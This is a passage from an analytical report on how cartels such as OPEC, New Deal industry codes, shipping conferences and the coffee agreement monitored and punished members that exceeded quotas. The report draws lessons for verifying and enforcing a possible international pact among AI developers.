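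Ewan Scott (2026), in *900,000 Bpd Data Gap Undermines Iraq's Push*, reported a gap of 900,000 barrels a day between Iraq's own production figures and independent estimates, which did not help Iraq's case. A country gains by underreporting output when it has a quota, but by appearing to produce more when it is negotiating its baseline. If Iraq's figures are too high, its capacity claim looks inflated, and if they are too low, it may have been hiding overproduction.

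### Counting the barrels

OPEC judges compliance mainly by its *secondary sources*, a panel of outside organisations whose monthly estimates it averages. The panel includes trade publications, consultancies and firms that track tankers. These firms can follow a ship by satellite and estimate its cargo from how low it sits in the water. Adding up a country's shipments gives its exports. Its production also includes the oil it refines at home or puts into storage, which is harder to measure from outside than exports are. For example, a country that exports 3 million barrels a day, refines 800,000 at home and puts 100,000 into storage produces 3.9 million barrels a day.

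OPEC+ has changed the panel twice in recent years. In 2022 it dropped the International Energy Agency (IEA), which mostly represents oil-importing countries, and added the consultancies Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. In February 2025, MEES reported, it replaced Rystad and the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) with Kpler, OilX and ESAI. The panel had seven members before that change, according to The Conclave's *OPEC drops U.S. EIA as a secondary source assessing oil production*, so the change brought it to eight. Argus, Platts and Wood Mackenzie were among those that stayed. Energy Aspects (2025), which owns OilX, says OilX combines conventional oil statistics with satellite and shipping data.

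OPEC said only that the 2025 change resulted from an analysis by its own secretariat. BOE Report mentioned, as background, OPEC's clashes with Donald Trump, who had again demanded more oil. Nothing shows that OPEC removed the American agency because of its estimates, but an organisation that picks its own monitors could remove one for that reason.

Whether a member has exceeded its quota can depend on which count is used, even when all the counts are honest. In June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran, Saudi Arabia moved oil around as a precaution. According to S&P Global (2025), it then reported production of 9.75 million barrels a day and "supply to market" of 9.36 million, which left out oil going into storage. Platts estimated its production at 9.54 million. The Saudi quota was about 9.37 million, so the country had complied by its supply figure, but had overproduced by about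 380,000 barrels a day by its own production figure and by about 170,000 by Platts's estimate.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a larger example. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that OPEC's panel put the country's crude output in September 2026 at 3.917 million barrels a day, while the IEA put it at about 4.4 million. The UAE had left the group by then, but the panel's figure was 470,000 barrels a day above the quota the country would have had in May if it had stayed. The two estimates therefore differed by about as much as the panel's figure exceeded that quota. The state oil company said the data were wrong but gave none of its own.

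The UAE was over its quota by either estimate, though. Uncertainty of this size can hide only a small amount of overproduction.

### The auditors and the price collapse

In the mid-1980s OPEC tried using accountants to monitor its members, who were pumping too much and undercutting official prices through barter and other disguised discounts. At a conference in Geneva on 26 December 1984, OPEC set up a council of five ministers to restore discipline, according to MEES's *OPEC Watchdog Council About to Appoint Auditors to Monitor Production*. The council chose the Dutch accounting firm Klynveld Kraayenhof as auditor. *Time* reported that a later meeting in Geneva, the ministers' sixth in a year, produced plenty of talk about stopping the discounts but no real action.

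The accountants needed access to the books of the governments they were checking, and members limited it. The accountants also sought evidence that no oil ministry controlled. MEES's *OPEC Auditors Ask Lloyds to Track Tankers* reported that they had hired Lloyd's of London to follow tankers and verify exports, an early version of what Kpler and OilX now do.

None of this helped much while Saudi Arabia, as the *swing producer*, was cutting its own output to offset the others' overproduction and hold up the price. It stopped in the summer of 1985, partly to show the other members that they could not take its help for granted, according to Gullfaks Industriminne's *OPEC’s fading market power*. In the six months to December, almost every member breached or ignored OPEC's resolutions (Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Drops Its Effort to Control Prices, Output*). In July 1986 virtually every member was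 producing more than its old quota, and the Saudis were unwilling to be the only country to observe one (Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Said to Have Exceeded OPEC Quota*).

Saudi output roughly doubled, while the price of oil fell from around $30 a barrel to around $10. Saudi Arabia was selling about twice the oil at a third of the price, so punishing overproduction cost it about a third of its oil revenue. A member that could not raise its output lost about two thirds, whether or not it had cheated.

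The Saudis knew which members had overproduced, but they could not punish only those members, because all the members' oil sells into one world market and a glut lowers the price for everyone. The cartel in Green and Porter's model also punishes all its members, but it does so because it can't tell what any one of them did.

The collapse brought the members back to negotiations. In December 1986 they agreed on new quotas to support a price of $18, but by March 1987 the financially weaker members were consistently exceeding theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Losing Grip on Oil Prices*. That September OPEC announced that three oil ministers would visit all 13 members to ask for restraint (Associated Press' *Committee Will Urge Halt to Production Quota ‘Cheating’*).

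In December 1987 OPEC decided to bring the accountants back on stricter terms, with simultaneous visits to every country and monthly reports (MEES's *Audit Firm to Visit OPEC Member Countries* (1988)). A second round of visits, planned for May 1988, covered all 12 signatories of the latest agreement, including Iran, whose participation had been in doubt (MEES's *OPEC Auditors to Start Second Round of Monitoring Visits on 23 May* (1988)). The new audits may have improved the figures, but overproduction remained normal for the next two decades.

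### How much members overproduce

The political scientist Jeff Colgan compared OPEC's quotas with the EIA's monthly production figures for 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole exceeded its quota 96% of the time. Its nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009.

Dibooglu and AlGudhea, in *All Time Cheaters Versus Cheaters in Distress*, found a much lower average of 3.4% for January 1986 to March 2004. The two studies cover different years and groups of members, and they also use different production counts. Dibooglu and AlGudhea took theirs from OPEC's own statistics.

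Average compliance differed widely among members. The UAE exceeded its quota by 17.6%, Qatar by 5%, Kuwait by 3.8% and Libya by 2.9%, while Indonesia fell short by 1.7%. Most members overproduced after large falls in the oil price and produced less than their quotas after large rises, as one would expect of governments that need a certain income from oil. This pattern is nearly the reverse of Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, in which firms are most tempted to cheat when business is good.

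Periods of unusually low cheating also ended faster than periods of unusually high cheating. When cheating was unusually low for the current oil price, about 35% of the gap from its usual level closed each month, so the gap halved in about seven weeks. When cheating was unusually high, only about 8% of the gap closed each month, and halving it took almost nine months.

Saudi Arabia neither raised nor cut its output in response to ordinary overproduction by other members. It raised output only when the overproduction was very large. One of the two researchers worked for the Saudi central bank, but the finding fits what happened in 1985. It also suggests that other members could expect to exceed their quotas moderately without Saudi retaliation.

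*The Incentive to Cheat* (Griffin and Xiong, 1997) calculated what different strategies would earn each member. It concluded that punishing cheats was the best strategy for the Saudis whatever the others did. It also found that small producers' generous quotas reduced their incentive to cheat without removing it, and that limited reserves reduced the incentive considerably. An AI pact would be harder to sustain than OPEC in this respect, because a country can later sell the oil it leaves in the ground, while an AI developer can't store unused computing time and its chips soon become outdated.

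### Whether the quotas restrain anyone

OPEC could be working even if its members often overproduce, because ministers may expect everyone to pump 10% too much and set the quotas 10% lower to allow for it. Colgan therefore also looked for signs that members produced less than they would have without OPEC.

Colgan found no evidence that OPEC restrains its members' production. Countries that joined OPEC raised their output about as fast afterwards as before. For the nine main members together, changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in production. Across 42 oil-producing countries, members extracted their reserves no more slowly than comparable non-members, after he controlled for factors such as investment risk, war and reserves relative to population. In Levi and Colgan, *Does OPEC Matter?*, he concluded that there was no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel.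 The Cato Institute (2023) likewise considered it more a political club than an effective cartel.

The monthly test is weaker than it looks, because output can move against quotas for reasons unrelated to cheating. In April 2025, for example, OPEC+ output fell by 106,000 barrels a day although quotas had just risen (S&P Global, 2025). The comparison between countries is better evidence, but most members have unusually large reserves for their populations, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from that of having so much oil.

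The economists John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker studied production data from 1970 to 2014 instead of quotas, Site Selection reported. In a competitive market, producers should generally extract the oil that costs least to extract first. If countries with very cheap oil leave it in the ground while others pump expensive oil, someone may be holding back output to raise the price. They found this pattern and attributed part of it to OPEC's market power.

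Their result need not contradict Colgan's. He accepted that Saudi Arabia probably has some market power, and Saudi restraint would leave a good deal of cheap oil in the ground even if no other member kept to its quota. Levi noted in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?* that there was little agreement on whether OPEC is effective. There is fairly strong evidence that Saudi Arabia influences the market, but only weak evidence that quotas restrain the other members' production.

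### Repaying the extra barrels

Since 2020, OPEC+ has had a milder response to overproduction than a price war. A country that pumps too much is supposed to compensate by later pumping less than its quota. In March 2025, seven members, including Iraq, Kazakhstan and the UAE, accepted a schedule of such cuts until June 2026, totaling between 189,000 and 435,000 barrels a day.

This is more lenient than the lysine cartel's rule, under which a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from companies that sold less than theirs. A country that pumps an extra barrel now and gives one up two years later has in effect taken an interest-free loan. If it discounts the future at 10% a year and the price stays the same, the later barrel costs it only 83% of what the extra one earned. Overproduction would therefore pay even if every country repaid in full.

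Kazakhstan did not make up for its earlier overproduction on time. It pumped far above its quota for much of 2025, and its energy minister said in the spring that national interests came first. Western oil companies have large stakes in the country's biggest fields, which made it harder for the government to order cuts. An AI pact between governments would face the same problem, because companies would have to carry it out.

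In 2025, Saudi Arabia and its partners raised quotas faster than planned. Many analysts saw this partly as a punishment for Iraq and Kazakhstan for overproducing, since more oil meant lower prices. Argus Media reported that eight members reversed 2.2 million barrels a day of earlier cuts during the year and began reversing another 1.65 million in October. Higher quotas also make overproducers appear more compliant, because some of the oil they were already pumping above quota now falls within it.

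In November 2025 the ministers stressed "the critical importance of adhering to full conformity and the compensation mechanism", according to Al Riyadh Daily's *40th OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting Issues Press Statement*. They repeated the sentence word for word in June 2026 (Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*). By then the war with Iran had made it difficult to tell which countries were compensating for earlier overproduction.

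### Quotas during the Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026 and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Gulf oil exports. Brent has since ranged between $72 and $114 a barrel. Members that could still export had more reason than usual to pump, while others could not have sold the oil their quotas allowed.

The UAE announced in April that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+, and it left on 1 May. *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) traced the decision to years of growing tension. By September, UAE crude output was 15% higher than in February. Rystad's analyst thought that leaving had clearly helped, while Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects gave more weight to the country's willingness to take risks and restart exports earlier than its neighbours. The UAE, which had the worst average compliance record in Dibooglu and AlGudhea's study, no longer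 had a quota.

The seven countries that now manage output month by month last agreed to an increase in August. In November they kept their targets for December at the September level (Lee, 2026, *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels*). These targets had little effect in much of the Gulf, because most members there were still pumping less than they were allowed (EconoTimes, 2026, *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels*).

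On 29 November OPEC+ was supposed to use the consultants' capacity figures to help set quotas for 2027, but Iraq challenged the figures and the ministers postponed the decision. Members can hold further talks with the consultants until the end of March, and the next full meeting is in June. Delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that current targets would continue through the first quarter, but the official statement, unlike earlier ones, listed no quotas for the coming year. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, blamed the delay on stubborn members and said Iraq wanted an unreasonably high capacity estimate.

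The next day Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. Iraq's oil ministry denied it within hours and called its objection "purely technical", according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026). The denial still stood on 2 December (Lee, *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*, 2026). Even if Iraq never meant to leave, the UAE had just shown that a large producer could. Fear of another departure makes it harder to impose the consultants' findings on a member that rejects them.

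### When members kept their quotas

OPEC and its partners, known as OPEC+, reported in 2017 that they had together cut production by more than they had promised, but compliance varied widely among members. Saudi Arabia's extra cuts and the collapse of Venezuela's oil industry made up for overproduction by Iraq.

In 2020 members carried out most of a cut of almost 10 million barrels a day. The pandemic had destroyed so much demand that extra oil was hard to sell, so members had less to gain than usual from cheating. A brief price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia that spring had also reminded them what would happen without an agreement, which is the threatened punishment in the repeated game.

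Colgan found that when members stayed within their quotas, the cause was often a strike or an accident. The Gulf states' low output in 2026 has a similar explanation. Members have complied when they could not produce more, when extra oil would have earned them little, or when Saudi Arabia made up the difference. Better counting does not explain compliance in any of these cases, but nobody could have worked out who owed compensation without a reliable count.

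An AI pact could have excellent evaluators and still, like OPEC, struggle to punish the breaches they find. If the only response to a proven breach were for everyone to resume racing, the other developers would probably overlook small breaches, as the Saudis did. A large breach would force them either to give in or to resume racing, which would endanger people outside the pact, whereas the 1986 oil glut at least gave the public cheap oil. A workable penalty would have to hurt the developer that broke the agreement, do little harm to the others, and be impossible to escape by leaving the pact.

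OPEC's founders had a model in the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that could order oil companies to cut production. OPEC has no such power over its members, because they are sovereign states that can leave the organization, whereas companies producing oil in Texas were bound by the state's authority.

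## Legal cartels monitored or supervised by governments

Unlike the lysine producers, who had to hide their arrangements, a lawful cartel can openly write down its rules, send inspectors into its members' offices and collect fines from those that cheat. If a government makes the limits compulsory, a company can't escape them by leaving the cartel, the way the UAE escaped OPEC's limits. But someone still has to be willing to impose the penalties, and governments have often helped the companies they supervised more than they helped the public.

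### What firms write down when the law allows it

Finland tolerated most cartels until 1993 and kept a register of them. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, studied all 898 on the register and examined the contracts of 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels in detail. Plywood makers had to report their sales, deliveries and production to their association twice a month, and a certified auditor had to confirm the figures twice a year. The glass cartel could order members to cut production or temporarily close a plant, with compensation. When contracts included fines, they were usually a percentage of sales or a similar measure. Cartels with quotas provided for monitoring, enforcement and fines more often than those that only fixed prices.

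Although the contracts were lawful, a member could not count on a court to enforce them. Long-serving officials remembered only one lawsuit over a cartel contract, in the early 1980s. The court awarded damages, and the case led to a 1988 law that made the penalties in such contracts void. Several contracts sent disputes to private arbitration, but the hearings were confidential, so nobody knows how often members used it.

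In Austria a registered cartel contract was legally binding, and members could go to court over a breach, though the judge could reduce the fine. *Registered cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2017) reports that almost three quarters of 80 such contracts set out some form of punishment. By law, a contract could not require more than six months' notice from a member that wanted to leave, or penalise it for leaving. An AI pact on these terms would let a developer leave lawfully in order to speed up, and its rivals would have at most six months to prepare.

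Both registers record what firms promised, which may differ from what they did. The American cases below left better evidence of how members behaved.

### Texas oil and the shipping permit

In the early 1930s the huge East Texas oilfield produced so much that prices collapsed. On 2 September 1931 the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil as well as railways, limited the field to 400,000 barrels a day and each well to 225. According to *The Oil Wars*, the price of crude jumped almost overnight from 2 cents a barrel to 85 cents. An extra 100 barrels were now worth $85 instead of $2, which gave operators a strong temptation to exceed their limits. They pumped this "hot oil" and smuggled it across state lines, even while the National Guard occupied the field under martial law. The limit per well was also the same regardless of how much land an operator had or how productive the well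 was, which gave the owners of the best wells a grievance.

The courts made enforcement harder. According to the Texas State Library, one court ruled that the commission could limit output only to prevent physical waste, and that limiting it to support prices was price fixing. The state legislature then passed a law allowing limits based on market demand. But the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the governor's martial law order, which left the commission to monitor 9,300 wells without armed support. Its field inspectors were underqualified and vulnerable to intimidation. Some producers obtained federal court orders against the limits, others ignored the limits, and prices fell, according to the Texas State Library.

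In February 1935, Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act, which banned shipping oil across state lines if it was produced above a state's limits. Companies then needed a certificate to ship oil out of Texas. A federal board in Kilgore ruled on their applications and worked with the state commission to inspect wells and identify violators, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*. Federal courts handled prosecutions, and *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935* puts the maximum fine at $2,000.

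The permit shifted the burden of proof to companies, which had to account for their oil before moving it to customers in other states. Until then, the state had to catch operators overproducing at any of thousands of wells. A railway or pipeline is also harder to hide than a valve opened at night. The act was due to expire in June 1937, but by that February a Senate subcommittee was considering a bill to make it permanent, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937).

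*Railroad Commission* credits the Texas agency with supporting oil prices and conserving the state's reserves. The state limits and the federal permits worked together, so it is hard to say how much the permits achieved alone. But the state had struggled for years to enforce its limits without the permits.

### The codes of the National Recovery Administration

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let American industries write "codes of fair competition", which became law once the president signed them. Firms could agree on prices, output and capacity in return for raising wages. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) describes how the system worked and why it failed within a year.

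Industry executives themselves generally supervised the codes. More than 400 of the 765 codes required firms to file their prices with the code authority, the body that ran the code, and to announce price changes in advance. Hosiery makers had to submit weekly reports on shipments and monthly reports on production, costs, stocks and wages. The steel code banned new blast furnaces.

A firm that suspected a rival of a violation could complain to the National Recovery Administration (NRA), which had 54 state and branch offices and about 1,400 compliance staff. Those offices could investigate and threaten, but only the national director in Washington could impose a sanction. The main sanction was taking away the violator's Blue Eagle, an emblem that showed a firm was complying. President Roosevelt had asked consumers to buy only from firms that displayed it. The law also provided for a fine of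 up to $500 and up to six months in prison for each day of a violation, but the NRA had to refer cases to other federal authorities to seek these penalties.

Taylor and Klein set out when a firm would comply:

**θ₁B + θ₂F ≥ G + γ**

B is the business a firm expects to lose without its Blue Eagle, and F is the cost of a fine or prison sentence. θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances the firm assigns to losing the Blue Eagle and to being fined or imprisoned. G is the extra profit from cheating, and γ is the cost of complying, mainly the higher wages. The left side depends on what firms believe about enforcement, so compliance can collapse even if the law and the actual chance of punishment stay the same.

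The NRA's offices processed 155,102 complaints. They upheld 88,872, which they handled through persuasion and threats, and referred another 7,136 to Washington. Only 564 cases reached the courts, or about one for every 170 complaints upheld or referred. At that rate, a $500 fine had an expected cost of about $3. The researchers think firms did not know this in 1933 but learned that cheating was safe as the first violators went unpunished, and that this is why complaints surged in the spring of 1934.

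Consumers also lost interest in the Blue Eagle emblem. In eight newspapers, the share of advertisements that displayed it fell from as much as 44% in the autumn of 1933 to about 22% in January 1934 and 5% a year later. Complaints about trade practices tended to be more numerous when fewer advertisements displayed the emblem, but it is unclear which came first, since firms may have dropped it because the codes were already failing. In Lincoln, Nebraska, the local compliance board estimated in December 1933 that only 30% of firms were complying, although almost all displayed the emblem. The board's members resigned because Washington had done nothing about the cases they sent.

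The NRA's lawyers had been slow to sue because they feared that the courts would strike down the law. In the spring of 1934 they turned to prosecuting a few prominent firms, preferably before sympathetic judges, to make punishment look common, but it was too late. The executive officer of the lumber code said that most firms had complied for months mainly out of fear, and that the government should have prosecuted violators from the start. The Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional in May 1935.

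*The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* (Taylor 2002) found that the codes reduced manufacturing output overall. Some codes worked better than others. *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Taylor 2007) compared 66 industries month by month and found that output fell most where codes restricted new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board. But the requirement to file data helped only until the wave of breakdowns in the spring of 1934. Reports on rivals are of little use once firms believe that nobody will act on them. A ban on new blast furnaces needs less policing, because they are expensive and conspicuous. *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance* (Schuldt and Taylor 2018) found that industries that already had a trade association also colluded more successfully.

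Taylor and Klein also review work by the economists Matthew Krepps and Barbara Alexander. Krepps found that profit margins rose much more in industries whose codes required firms to file their prices openly. Alexander found that collusion was less profitable where firms' costs differed widely, because low-cost firms resumed undercutting the others once they saw they could. If the same holds for AI, the developer that can improve its models most cheaply has the most to gain from breaking a pact.

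Two studies used plant records to test for collusion under the codes. In a competitive cement market, a plant with a low-cost neighbour has to charge less. Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, found this pattern before the codes took effect, but once they did, a neighbour's costs had no effect on a plant's price. The evidence on macaroni is more mixed. The head of the macaroni code spent 1934 pleading with the government to prosecute large firms for breaking its price rules. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, nevertheless found that prices became more alike and responded less to costs, both signs of collusion, but that margins did not rise.

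### Surprise inspections in shipping and air travel

Shipping lines that serve the same route have long formed *conferences*, which fix freight rates for their members. The FTC explains that US law has exempted approved conference agreements from the antitrust laws since 1916. Members cheated by secretly refunding part of the price to big customers. In 1961 Congress, worried that conferences policed their members too laxly, told the regulator to reject any agreement without effective policing provisions, according to a court opinion published by Justia.

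Two conferences on routes between Japan and the United States, with 20 and 15 members, gave the job to a "neutral body", an international accounting firm that the members chose by a two-thirds vote. The D.C. Circuit's *States Marine Lines Inc v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1967) describes the procedure:

1. The neutral body receives a written complaint and keeps the complainant's name secret.
2. Its investigators may arrive without notice and demand any records they consider relevant.
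3. If they find reasonable grounds for suspicion, the accused line has 15 days to prepare, or longer if the neutral body agrees. It can then defend itself at a hearing with a lawyer.
4. The neutral body decides whether the evidence is persuasive, without applying the rules of a court. It can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for a first offence, rising to $30,000 for a fourth.
5. Its decision is final.

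States Marine, a member that the neutral body had fined under an earlier version of these rules, challenged the system as unfair. The judges accepted the surprise visits, since advance notice would guarantee that a line hid its records. They also accepted keeping complainants' names secret, because a line that reported a rival's rebate would anger the customer that had received it and could lose any chance of that customer's business.

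The court was less satisfied with the neutral body's independence. The original rules had barred the body from having any ties to members, and States Marine had escaped its earlier fines because of a violation of that rule. But few accounting firms had the expertise and international reach for the work, and many of those that did had shipping lines as clients. The conferences therefore relaxed the rule to exclude only a firm that worked for the accused. The neutral body could still work for the accuser, act as both prosecutor and judge, and rely on evidence that the accused never saw. The judges held that the accounting profession's ethical standards were not enough protection against abuse. They required some form of independent review and suggested arbitrators who would see only the evidence shown to the accused.

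The neutral body had stronger powers than the Sugar Institute, but the results were poor. The court observed that conferences in general had tried to stop secret rebates "without notable success". It attributed much of the difficulty to the business being international, which limited what a government or a conference could do.

Airlines had a similar arrangement. According to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), its members agreed on international fares after 1946, subject to government approval. IATA's own Compliance Division policed the fares. Southern Cross Review's *The Rise and Fall of the Airlines* reports that even a free drink in economy class counted as a minor offence.

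IATA's inspectors could pose as customers to check an airline's fares without relying on its books. In the early 1970s they looked into complaints that some airlines in the South Pacific were undercutting the agreed fares. According to a news report in the archive Papers Past, the inspectors wrote to the airlines there in the name of a fictitious organisation and asked for discounts. Only Air New Zealand agreed, and it sold nine first-class tickets for the price of eight to a person acting for the inspectors.

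Such tests can uncover a discount that an airline is trying to hide, but they don't help when airlines cut fares openly. Time's *Air Fare Warfare* reported that a dozen carriers had begun to advertise youth fares between the United States and Europe at up to $253 below the normal peak-season price. Four of the largest airlines were reportedly ready to leave IATA if it did not approve wider cuts. An evaluator could similarly pose as a customer to test whether an AI developer's released model keeps to agreed safeguards, but could not use this method to test models that the developer uses only internally.

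### Coffee certificates

Under the International Coffee Agreement, the buyers' governments helped police the sellers. From the early 1960s, coffee-producing and coffee-consuming countries agreed on export quotas to keep prices reasonable and supplies stable, according to *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 2015). The exporters depended heavily on coffee, which brought in 51% of Colombia's reported export earnings in 1985 and between 25% and 63% of those of five Central American countries.

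Each shipment of coffee needed a certificate of origin, which an approved agency in the exporting country issued under the International Coffee Organization's *Rules for the Application of a System of Certificates of Origin* of 1978. The certificate was valid only if it carried official stamps matching the coffee's weight. The organisation could therefore compare a country's exports with its quota, as the tracking firms now do for OPEC, but with documents instead of estimates. Importing members turned away other members' coffee if it arrived without a certificate. The Senate Finance Committee noted that this helped exporting countries police their own quotas. An exporter that had used up its stamps could still grow and ship more coffee, but it could not lawfully sell the extra in the main markets.

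An exporting member of the coffee agreement could sell coffee to countries outside it. Traders used the name "tourist coffee" for beans that went to such a country on paper but ended up in a member's market. The agreement's certificates were meant to prevent this. The United States also required them for coffee it re-exported, and gave its president the power to limit imports from non-members. These measures show where governments expected evasion, but not how much coffee evaded the controls. An AI pact that limited computing power would face the same problem if a country outside the pact bought chips and passed them on to a developer inside it.

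The quotas collapsed in 1989. Consumers increasingly wanted smoother arabica coffee, while traders complained that the quotas kept supply from following demand. A large German trading firm said the agreement had "failed because it was unable to adapt to changing market conditions", according to Global Coffee Report's *Information central*. The quotas were more at fault than the certificates, since accurate stamps could not correct a limit that no longer suited the market. An AI pact with a fixed ceiling on capability or computing power could become outdated much faster.

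The certificates continued to be used to collect statistics. A later coffee treaty, published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2007), did not require importing countries to demand them while quotas were suspended. During those periods, the exporting countries, which the system had been designed to check, were responsible for the certificates' proper use.

### Whom the supervisors protected

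Each of these governments had a public purpose, such as conserving oil, ending the Depression or keeping shipping services reliable, but their supervision often served the companies. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. It can happen without bribery, because the companies know the industry best, attend every meeting and have much at stake, while each customer loses only a little.

Austria shows how this can happen even when consumers are represented. Firms had to give the cartel court an economic justification for their agreement, but according to Fink and colleagues, the court never rejected an agreement for lacking one. The Chamber of Labour, which was supposed to represent consumers as well as workers, often accepted cartels as part of a wider bargain with business. A separate committee normally approved price rises based on higher costs but had no procedure for lowering prices when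 costs fell. Cement prices rose with energy costs in 1973 and 1979, but when energy became cheaper in the 1980s, the cement cartel kept the savings.

The NRA received more than 700 draft codes in its first six weeks and had little chance to examine what it was approving, so the early codes came close to what an unrestrained cartel would have written. In Texas, the commission had a real conservation problem, because bad drilling had left millions of barrels trapped underground. But it also kept output well below market demand, as the Texas State Library notes, and that supported prices. Importing countries that turned away uncertified coffee helped enforce limits that could raise coffee prices for their own citizens.

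Supervisors sometimes rejected cartel arrangements. The US secretary of agriculture turned down the sugar refiners' code, and a 1975 Austrian ruling declared a bidding ring illegal. US antitrust law guards against regulatory capture to some extent, because it exempts certain private restraints on competition only if a state actively supervises them.

Capture would probably take a different form in an AI pact than in a price cartel. Members of a price cartel want strict enforcement against one another because their profits depend on it, so a captured supervisor will still look for cheating but let the cartel overcharge the public. AI developers might press for lenient audits of themselves and strict audits of newcomers. The pact would then keep competitors out without making the incumbents' models safer. An evaluator that finds many faults in small companies and few in large ones would deserve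 suspicion.

### The closest precedent for auditing AI developers

The shipping conferences come closest to the government-backed auditing that Amodei and others have proposed. A public authority had to approve the agreement and require effective policing, while private specialists carried out the inspections. These inspectors could enter a company without notice, see its confidential records and impose a fine, and they answered to the members as a group. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to the board of the company it audits. US shipping law lets carriers give otherwise protected information to "an independent neutral body" that polices their agreement, according to the text quoted by DPI USA. AI evaluators would need a similar legal provision to examine a developer's secrets without passing them to its rivals.

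The court's objections also apply to AI. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and those that can may also want to work for the developers. Requiring strict independence might leave nobody qualified to do the job. In that case, a separate panel should be able to review an evaluator's findings, and a developer should be able to answer the evidence against it without learning which employee or rival complained.

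The Texas permits and the coffee certificates had a better enforcement mechanism, because producers earn little from oil and coffee until they sell them. A government could similarly require a permit before a developer releases a model. But a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research without shipping anything across a border. Permits would be more useful earlier, when chips leave the factory or a company builds a data centre, though evaluators would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

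Under the 1961 shipping law, the regulator's main threat was to reject a conference's agreement, which worried the members because the agreement made them money. But cancelling an AI pact would not punish a developer that wanted to race, and it would release all the others from their commitments. A government would have to penalise the offending company and keep the pact in force. The fines would have to be much larger than the $30,000 that a shipping line risked, perhaps a share of revenue, as in many of the Finnish contracts. The NRA's experience suggests that the government should fine the first serious offender, before other developers conclude that it will never impose penalties.

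## How competition authorities uncover secret cartels

A competition authority tries to break up illegal cartels, often starting without knowing that a cartel exists, whereas the NRA's compliance staff and the shipping lines' neutral bodies tried to hold agreements together. An outside verifier of an AI pact would also want the agreement to last, but a developer that broke the pact would hide from the verifier much as price fixers hide from the authorities.

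Authorities have two main ways of uncovering secret cartels. They offer *leniency*, which is immunity or a reduced penalty, to a member that reports the cartel. They also use *screens*, which are statistical tests for signs of collusion in prices, bids or market shares. The OECD recommends that governments use both.

### The race to confess

The United States introduced leniency for companies in 1978, but only about one company a year applied until the government revised the policy in 1993, according to O'Brien (2017), in *Leniency Program FAQ Updates*. Since then, a company has been able to qualify even after an investigation has begun. The Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* covers price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets. It works as follows:

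1. A company that discovers its own part in a cartel asks the department's Antitrust Division for a *marker*, which holds its place in line while it gathers the facts.
2. Only one applicant per conspiracy can receive leniency. A company that calls a day later can still plead guilty and cooperate, but it loses its chance of immunity.
3. The successful applicant hands over its evidence and makes its employees available for interviews and testimony until the case is over.
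4. In return, the company and its cooperating employees escape criminal convictions and fines. Customers can still sue the company, but not for the triple damages that the other members face.

European authorities also reduce the fines of companies that come forward after the first. In the truck cartel, MAN reported first and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Daimler, Iveco and Volvo/Renault received reductions based on when and how much they helped (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*).

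Two cartel members deciding whether to confess are in something like the quarries' dilemma. Let V be what a firm expects to earn by keeping the cartel going, F the fine, and p the chance that the authority catches the cartel unaided. If both firms report, each has an even chance of being first. A firm that thinks its partner will report with probability q does better by staying silent only if

**(1 − q)(V − pF) > qF/2**

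The left side is what silence earns if the partner is silent too. The right side is the extra fine the firm expects to pay if it leaves the race to its partner. If V is $30 million, a firm stays silent as long as its fear of the partner stays below these levels:

| Fine | 10% chance that the authority finds the cartel unaided | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 74% | 71% |
| $100 million | 29% | 9% |
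| $200 million | 9% | Always reports |

If fines are large, a little distrust is enough to make cartel members race to confess. A firm facing a small fine may stay silent even when it thinks its partner will probably confess, and better detection hardly changes that. The OECD says a successful leniency programme needs, among other things, a credible threat that authorities will detect cartels without it. Economists have estimated that 80–90% of US leniency applications came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation, so leniency seems to have done more to complete cases than to start them.

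The race for immunity also turns the records a cartel keeps to monitor its members into evidence against it. Scorecards like those of the lysine producers record who took part, what they agreed and whether they complied, which is most of what a prosecutor has to prove. A member that keeps few records finds it harder to catch a cheating partner and has less to offer the authorities if it needs immunity.

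### What leniency has achieved

Authorities count only the cartels they find, so a rise in convictions could mean that they have become better at finding cartels or that there are more cartels to find. Suppose that 100 cartels exist, 10 new ones form each year, and cartels end only when the authority finds them. If it finds 10% of them a year, it finds 10 a year. If leniency doubles the rate of discovery, the authority finds 20 in the first year. If leniency also halves the number of new cartels each year, discoveries eventually fall to 5 a year. If the authority instead put in less effort, discoveries would fall at once and then recover as undetected cartels accumulated.

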